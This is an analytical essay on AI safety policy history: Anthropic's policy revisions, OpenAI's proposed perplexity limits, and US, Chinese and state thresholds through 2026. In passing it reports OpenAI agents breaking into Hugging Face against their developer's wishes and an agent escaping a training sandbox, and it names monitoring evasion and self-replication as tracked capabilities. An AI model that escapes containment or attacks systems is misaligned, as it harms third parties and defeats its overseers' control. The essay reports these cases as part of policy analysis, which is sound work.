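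A company can handle this uncertainty in its own decisions by assuming its model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did. OpenAI and others also added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models had crossed one. But "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for asking competitors or governments to do something expensive. Karnofsky came to think it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would reach early enough for companies to prevent serious risk, but late enough to persuade everyone else.

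### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied Anthropic would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. The new version removes that language. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as a commitment but moved stronger protections, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

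The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains the company's decisions to proceed. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals, and the company will publicly grade its own progress toward them.

Anthropic also changed one threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic no longer commits to making that case at either threshold, though it recommends that the industry make a similar one.

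Besides the ambiguity of test results, the people behind the revision gave two main reasons for it. One was that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company declared a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, which could be extremely damaging to the business. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he did not want to rely on that continuing.

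This is a serious problem for any rule under which a company judges itself, because the heavier the consequences of crossing a threshold, the less outsiders can trust the company's report that it hasn't crossed one. Two solutions are to lighten the consequences or to have someone else make the judgement. Anthropic mostly lightened the consequences. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report, though it has begun trying out wider reviews.

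The other reason was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions that amounted to nearly the same thing. The company argued that if it paused and its competitors didn't, less careful developers would take the lead. It had hoped governments would have stepped in by then, but found that they had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

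### Had Anthropic broken a promise?

Many people outside the company thought it had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their arguments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He was glad Anthropic had announced the change before it needed to, but argued that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them would make future agreements harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought these assurances helped make it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic.

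The documents support Habryka's memory. A critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's promise to stop scaling up, or hold back new models, if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep pace. After the revision, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them.

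Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revisions and that people should judge this one on its merits. He had begun pushing for it in February 2025, and he cited the year of work it took as evidence that Anthropic could not rewrite its commitments whenever it liked. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, admitted that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026, but thought the new commitments to openness still had some force. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the revision at first but became more positive, because they thought a company should admit its constraints rather than leave a commitment in place that it won't follow. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

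Anthropic's 2023 policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency. The second version made the commitment depend partly on competitors, since Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz pointed out that the third version goes further, because Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends to everyone.

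Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected that the company should never have published it and should face the consequences of having done so. His objection is fair, because people may rely on a promise until it is revised, even when the company has the right to revise it.

The episode also partly supports Soares, who doubted in 2023 that such policies would stop anyone. Anthropic complied with the threshold that required filters and better security, at what it called reasonable cost. But when it foresaw that later thresholds might require a long pause, it changed the policy before reaching them.

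### What caused alarm instead

Anthropic had hoped that crossing an important threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, it concluded that this had happened only to a small extent. Other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some had built similar classifiers, but switching on the ASL-3 safeguards had not produced a shared sense of danger. This is close to what Yudkowsky expected when he argued that no advance in AI would work as a fire alarm.

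Events later in 2026 seem to have had more effect. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in is harder to dismiss than a biology score because it has a victim. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported that discussions at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, felt notably more urgent that autumn, and attributed this to the break-in and a series of recent blog posts, including one from OpenAI. This is one journalist's impression of a conference whose participants already took AI risk seriously, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

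Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's, but OpenAI paused work twice later that year. In August, its threshold for critical cyber capabilities led it to pause some internal work with Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". The September pause was wider, but it followed an accident. The August pause, though partial, is a clear case of a threshold changing a decision.

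### Agreed limits

By then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was arguing that companies needed to act together. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki's position was that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but could not solve the problem alone. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested a yardstick that companies could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

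Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its loss is

−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is the same range if he used natural logarithms. He did not know what those abilities would be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

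Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past "successive capability thresholds". The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But as Constantin noted, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary on the post, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

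Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- Loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
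- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged the first problem, and his proposal allowed for other measurements. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among models with public weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would, since companies under a cap would put more effort into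 everything else.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, and a limit at 0.70 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character would fix this particular problem.

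Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI down. They agreed that companies could game it, though less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it produces a number. Given Anthropic's experience with biology tests, that is an advantage. But the number has no direct connection to any particular harm, whereas a biology test concerns the danger even when nobody can agree on what the result means. Kaplan would therefore track loss alongside a trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

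Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a different proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. He wanted legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and to give evaluators access like that of employees. The legislation would also set the pace of frontier development and impose "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human control.

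Amodei also announced a short delay that Anthropic would observe without waiting for anyone else. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei proposed that the law require 60 days or more. The rule avoids ambiguous danger tests because it applies to every such model, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. But it is not an if-then commitment, since the research can resume on the fifteenth day whatever Anthropic has learned about the model.

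## Would companies have built this without safety researchers?

People who already worried about AI risk took part in most of the company work that resembles an if-then commitment, so it is hard to know whether AI companies would have arrived at capability thresholds without them. They might have, since they had commercial reasons to test their products, and OpenAI was holding models back for fear of misuse as early as 2019. By late 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also both wanted limits on the whole industry.

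### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents at almost the same time. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple discoveries, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer.

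If Bell had never lived, Gray would probably have introduced a telephone at about the same time, so Bell made almost no difference to whether telephones exist. Barnes and Christiano would likewise have made almost no difference to whether companies adopted thresholds if someone else had been about to persuade companies to adopt them.

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to count, and estimates that about 2–3% of scientific papers have an independent twin. The rate for patents seems to be much lower. If the chance that someone else makes a particular discovery is *h* each year, the chance that it happens within *t* years is

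1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

If the chance that someone comes up with an idea is 2.5% a year, it is only 40% over 20 years. More people look for ideas that are obviously important, so Clancy also considers a rate of 10% a year. At that rate, an idea is very likely to appear eventually (88% over 20 years) but unlikely to appear soon (27% over three years, roughly the time between ARC's job advertisement and the EU's Code of Practice). Nobody has measured the rate for company policies.

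Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have many potential discoverers, but the details have few. Details matter a great deal in a policy. Oxygen is the same whoever isolates it, but if two people set out to control dangerous AI, one might propose a licence and the other an insurance requirement. Inventing a rule is also not enough, because a company has to be willing to adopt it even though it could cost the company money.

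Merton's condition about attention also matters here, because in 2022 most of the people thinking about how an AI company should prepare for catastrophic risks were safety researchers or close to them. Simultaneous invention therefore reduces the credit due to any one researcher much more than the credit due to the group.

### What companies were already doing

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, in February 2019. It released only the smallest at first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the other three one at a time over the next nine months. During that time, four outside research groups studied misuse, bias and ways to detect the model's writing.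 OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but little sign that those people had the skill to carry it out.

This staged release used size as a rough stand-in for danger and allowed time for tests before each step. But OpenAI made its decisions by weighing what it had learned along the way, including how people were using the smaller versions for good purposes. It also recognised that secrecy would not work for long, because others could build similar models. Students at Brown University built and published one, partly to show that it was possible.

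Other developers were cautious too. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their Grover model in increments, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). These cases are fairly good evidence that developers will sometimes delay releasing a model over ordinary worries about misuse, without an outside group pressing them to adopt a policy.

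OpenAI's next step came from safety engineering. Its 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code, included a hazard analysis (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). In a hazard analysis, engineers identify what could go wrong with a system and judge how likely and how severe each problem would be. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues explained the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Engineers usually have a good idea of how their systems fail, but nobody knew how Codex would fail, so the team started by testing what it could do. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it was poor at writing programs in which several processes run at once.

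The Codex work is the best evidence that companies could have reached dangerous capability evaluations by another route. The team had a practical reason, independent of any theory about superintelligence, to connect capability tests with risk assessment.

OpenAI went further with GPT-4, which outside experts helped to test before its release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety after training the model, including "deciding also what the standards were going to be". OpenAI therefore chose at least some of its standards when it already had a finished model that it wanted to release, which is what setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

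At the same hearing, Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for models "above a threshold of capabilities", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass particular tests before deployment, and independent auditors would check whether it met stated safety thresholds. Altman's proposal came four months before Anthropic published its policy and included most of an if-then commitment. The main thing missing was a list of the safeguards that a more dangerous model would need.

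Later that month, Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI that also supported licences for developers of highly capable models. Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls infrastructure such as electricity grids, and compared them to the emergency brakes on lifts and trains. The comparison suggests that Microsoft was drawing partly on ordinary engineering. But the company was OpenAI's largest partner, so its support for licensing is weak evidence that it reached the idea independently.

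### Safety researchers inside the companies

The OpenAI examples are not independent of safety researchers either. Miles Brundage, who helped write both the GPT-2 report and the Codex framework, had led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Jack Clark, who also helped write the GPT-2 report, later co-founded Anthropic. In his answer to Kennedy, Altman used the term "dangerous capability evaluations" and gave the example of a model that can replicate itself, an ability ARC had recently tested for in GPT-4.

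The other two witnesses at the hearing give a better idea of what people might have proposed without this influence. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and not "the technology itself". Under her proposal, riskier uses would have stricter rules, and companies would assess their systems for bias and other effects on the public. IBM had an AI ethics board and long experience with the technology, but Montgomery didn't propose a capability threshold. IBM later signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework by the deadline.

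Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, took the US Food and Drug Administration as his model. Before releasing a product widely, a company would have to convince outside experts that its benefits outweighed its harms, and an agency could recall it later. So drug regulation can lead someone to propose testing before release and a power to block release. But Marcus wanted reviewers to judge each product on its merits, without specifying a dangerous capability in advance. Of the three witnesses, only the one whose company had worked with ARC proposed a capability threshold, though three is a very small sample.

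Altman's support for regulation also turned out to depend on the political climate. Fortune (2025) called his May 2025 testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. In 2025 he wanted the US to "keep doing the things that have worked". OpenAI kept its own framework throughout, so the shift is evidence about its interest in binding rules, not about its willingness to set thresholds for itself.

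### Did other companies copy Anthropic?

Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed some success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's framework did appear three months after Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind's took eight months, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

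The order of publication does not show that either company was imitating Anthropic. Both were already preparing policies when they answered the UK government in October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and they could have started before that announcement. Karnofsky had reported in February that several companies were interested in regulating themselves in this way, and employees of both companies had argued in May that worrying test results should delay training. If researchers were promoting the same idea to all three companies, the companies could have produced similar policies without copying one another.

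Anthropic's example probably still helped. It showed that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business, and it gave the others a text to work from. A draft from either company dated before 19 September 2023 would be strong evidence that the company had not needed Anthropic's example to get started, but it would not show that the company had managed without safety researchers.

The pattern is clearer for Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. None had its own policy on capability scaling when it answered the UK government in October 2023. All three published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. If each company had been equally likely to publish in any of the 17 months from October 2023 to February 2025, the chance of all three choosing the last month would be about one in 5,000. Companies watch each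 other, so the real odds are less extreme, but these three could have copied Anthropic at any time in the previous year and did not.

Government pressure explains when companies published their frameworks much better than imitation does. Imitation may explain more of the content, because a company with a deadline is likely to start from an existing document. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published their frameworks after the Seoul summit, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published first versions before it, although Stelling and colleagues describe all 12 frameworks they studied as following the summit. The government pressure also depended partly on safety researchers, who were most likely the source of the UK's request for thresholds.

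### What would companies have adopted anyway?

Without ARC's evaluations team, Anthropic would probably still have written a similar policy within a year or two, because many of its staff had the same worries about catastrophic risks from AI and several other researchers were publishing related proposals in 2023. But if nobody had worried about those risks, the companies themselves would have been different. Altman told the Senate that the fear of AI doing significant harm to the world was "why we started the company".

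In a more useful case between these two, companies would have built the same models at the same speed, but with no safety researchers on staff or advising them.

Even without safety researchers, companies would almost certainly have started testing models before release at about the same time. Solaiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated offensive remarks after users deliberately fed them to it. Microsoft withdrew Tay and apologised. A company with customers and a reputation has good reason to avoid a repeat, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risks.

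Companies would probably have added tests for catastrophic harms one subject at a time. They would have started with cyberattacks, because large software companies already employ people to break into their own systems. Tests for biological weapons might have followed a year or two later, once government specialists began asking about them. Companies might not have tested for self-replication until an AI system caused an incident, because it is not an obvious thing to look for in a chatbot. OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2, for example, were mostly about what people would do with its writing.

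Thresholds fixed in advance would have come later still, and most would have been private. Engineers often set criteria that a product must meet before release, so a company might have had an internal rule that a filter must block 99% of test attacks. But publishing a limit on a model's abilities earns the company nothing and makes it easier for critics to catch it breaking its word. Companies would probably have waited to publish one until a regulator, an insurer or a large customer demanded it.

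Companies would have built some safeguards anyway. A model that costs $100 million to train is worth protecting from thieves, and companies would have added filters as complaints came in. They had much less reason to promise particular protections for a model they had not yet built. Safety researchers pressed for such promises, yet Stelling and colleagues found that companies still tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them beforehand. Without that pressure, companies might have made these promises only when a law required them.

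Without safety researchers, companies might never have voluntarily accepted a duty to hold back. They would still have delayed some models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but they would have decided case by case. A binding promise mainly benefits the public and other companies, while the burden falls on the company that makes it. In 2026 Anthropic gave up the broadest version of its promise, partly because its competitors had not made the same one. A company has much less to lose from such a duty if its competitors are bound by it too, and governments are better placed than any company to bind them all.

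## Would governments have arrived at it independently?

Governments had the power to bind every AI company at once, and decades of practice at keeping dangerous products off the market. But they might have used that power without ever writing down which abilities would make an AI model too dangerous. There is some evidence for this from 2026, when a US administration that had revoked its predecessor's AI rules forced a company to withdraw two models.

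### Drugs and computers

Since 1938, US companies have had to give the government evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Congress imposed this requirement after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Aircraft makers likewise need a certificate for each new design. In both industries, the company has to show that its product is safe, and the regulator can refuse approval.

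Some drug trials come surprisingly close to an if-then commitment. In a common design for first trials of cancer drugs, called 3+3, three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients try the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of them reacts. Two reactions at any dose end the increases. If *p* is the chance that a dose causes a serious reaction, the chance that the trial goes on to a higher dose is

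(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

That is about 49% when *p* is 30% and 17% when *p* is 50%. The rule is far from perfect, but researchers can calculate its error rate before treating anyone, which nobody can yet do for a test of whether an AI system would spread by itself.

Export controls are a closer precedent because they have long used performance cut-offs for computers. In 1998 a US company had to notify the government before selling China or Russia a computer capable of more than 2 billion theoretical operations per second. By 2002 the cut-off was 190 billion, because ordinary computers had become much faster. In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied a similar method to AI, with a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the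 rule.

These precedents make it likely that governments would have thought of testing, licences and numerical limits for AI. They also suggest that the limits would have been on hardware or computation, or that officials would have judged each model as a whole, as they do with drugs. Governments might also have regulated AI by its use, as the EU's first draft of the AI Act proposed.

### China's two kinds of threshold

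China had numerical test thresholds for chatbots by early 2024, and they owed little to AI safety researchers. Under a technical standard that supports the government's registration process, a company tests its model on banks of questions before offering it to the public. At least 90% of its sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard is mainly about content, including political content that the government forbids.

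The same document tells companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself, modify itself, or help with biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or limit for any of these. Chinese officials had their own reason to set thresholds for forbidden speech, but for catastrophic risks they had only issued a warning.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a fuller version, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "yellow lines" call for stronger safeguards and restricted release, and its "red lines" call for suspending development or release. This is effectively an if-then commitment. But Concordia AI is an AI safety organisation, the framework appeared almost two years after Anthropic's policy, and the laboratory's tests covered familiar subjects such as self-replication and strategic deception. The framework is therefore much better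 evidence that the idea spread to China than that China arrived at it independently.

### What California and New York took from companies

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities and how it applies safeguards based on its assessments. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

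Anthropic has claimed that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It has an interest in saying so, but the content of SB 53 supports the claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets government bodies check what they report. Legislators could leave the design to companies because several had already designed their own risk management.

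The California law makes a company's promises enforceable, but it does not define which capabilities are too dangerous or require a company to stop if it lacks a safeguard. A company that promises little therefore faces little legal risk. Anthropic meets the new requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California cannot necessarily enforce the commitments in the company's better-known policy.

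According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. That is true of the final version of New York's RAISE Act, but the state's legislature had passed an earlier version in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The earlier version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill closer to California's law. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

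Legislators in both states therefore first tried to impose a duty to hold back, then settled for published frameworks. But they did not come up with that duty on their own, since the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047.

### A threshold nobody outside can see

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*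 (2026), expressly states that this part may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

This government threshold is based on what a model can do, not on the computation used to train it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the approach to controls on technologies with civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors. It also describes a shift from AI safety to security. Officials with that background could plausibly have arrived at a cyber threshold without reading anything by METR.

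But the order attaches no safeguard to the threshold, only an opportunity for the government to look at the model. The threshold is also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and apply it, with no outside check. The framework that followed in August was not public either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Fortune (2026) reported that it did not clearly define either of those terms. Companies can't plan their safeguards around a threshold they don't know, and the public can't tell whether the government has applied it consistently.

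### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The government blocked a model before its own deadline for setting a threshold. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

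The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because the government did not publish its order or its evidence.

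The tool came from export controls, but it did not include the performance cut-off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the government most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

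Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless work more often. It also promised the government early access to future models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but according to Cyber Security News (2026), it reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic did not meet its obligations or circumstances changed. This reversed the order of an if-then commitment, since the government stopped the release first and the two sides worked out afterwards what would be enough to restart it.

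### Licensing in practice

OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will hardly treat the next request as optional. His October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what the unpublished framework left unclear, including which models it covered.

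The two articles share an author, so they count as one opinion, but people with different politics agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto licensing regime. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came close to confirming this when he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports.

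No published threshold determined any of these decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that safety advocates had long wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but that this decision was not based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic took much the same position about its own models.

The events of June 2026 are better evidence of the form of response a government chooses than of whether it would have noticed the danger without safety researchers. The executive order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of what an earlier Mythos model could do, and Anthropic worked with officials for about ten weeks as they developed their approach. The Commerce Department's testers came from the renamed US AI Safety Institute. The administration was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models,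 so safety may not have been its only motive.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have been enough?

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face came in July, too late to explain either the executive order or the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but it did affect Congress. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to a pending bill because of the attack. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in a letter that cited the summer's incidents as a reason for binding federal standards. The co-signers included Consumer Reports and Common Cause as well as AI safety organisations.

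So an incident of this kind would probably have led to some rules even if nobody had proposed capability thresholds. The drug law of 1938 came about in the same way. But a law written after an accident tends to address only that accident. Rules on containment would make it harder for agents to break out of a test, but they wouldn't stop a chatbot from helping someone grow a pathogen. They would also have come about three years after the first company policies.

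Officials would also have had to interpret the attack. The June order directed prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers, a description that fits an ordinary hacker much better than agents acting against their developer's wishes. Much of the public understanding of what the agents did came from an investigation by METR, one of the organisations absent from this counterfactual.

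### The proposals of late 2026

Senators were negotiating a broader bill by September. They were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a standard legal idea that requires no threshold. A company finds out whether its precautions were reasonable when an official or a court judges them.

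By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, summarised by Transformer, that would all set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is closer to drug regulation than to a company's framework.

A proposal from November comes much closer to an if-then commitment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy paper with no named author, would have federal agencies define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

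The paper models its levels on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels. Anthropic had used biosafety levels in the same way in 2023, and the paper's complaint that developers currently write their own safeguards shows that its author knew of company policies. But the author could have found either precedent without Anthropic, and presents the idea as ordinary national security practice. Of all the US proposals, this one is the best evidence that someone in government could have got the idea of matching safeguards to levels from older rules. However, it came three years later and includes loss of control, a concern that safety researchers had done most to promote.

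| Measure | Threshold fixed in advance | Safeguard fixed in advance | Duty to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Chosen and published by the company | Described by the company | Only if the company's framework has one |
| Executive Order 14409 | Set by the NSA, for cyber only, and secret | None | None |
| Export-control order | None published | None; agreed afterwards | Withdrawal until the government was satisfied |
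| Senate draft, September | None reported | "Reasonable steps" | Government could block a model |
| Unsigned framework, November | Hazard levels set by agencies | Set for each level | Not stated |

### Achiam's charge

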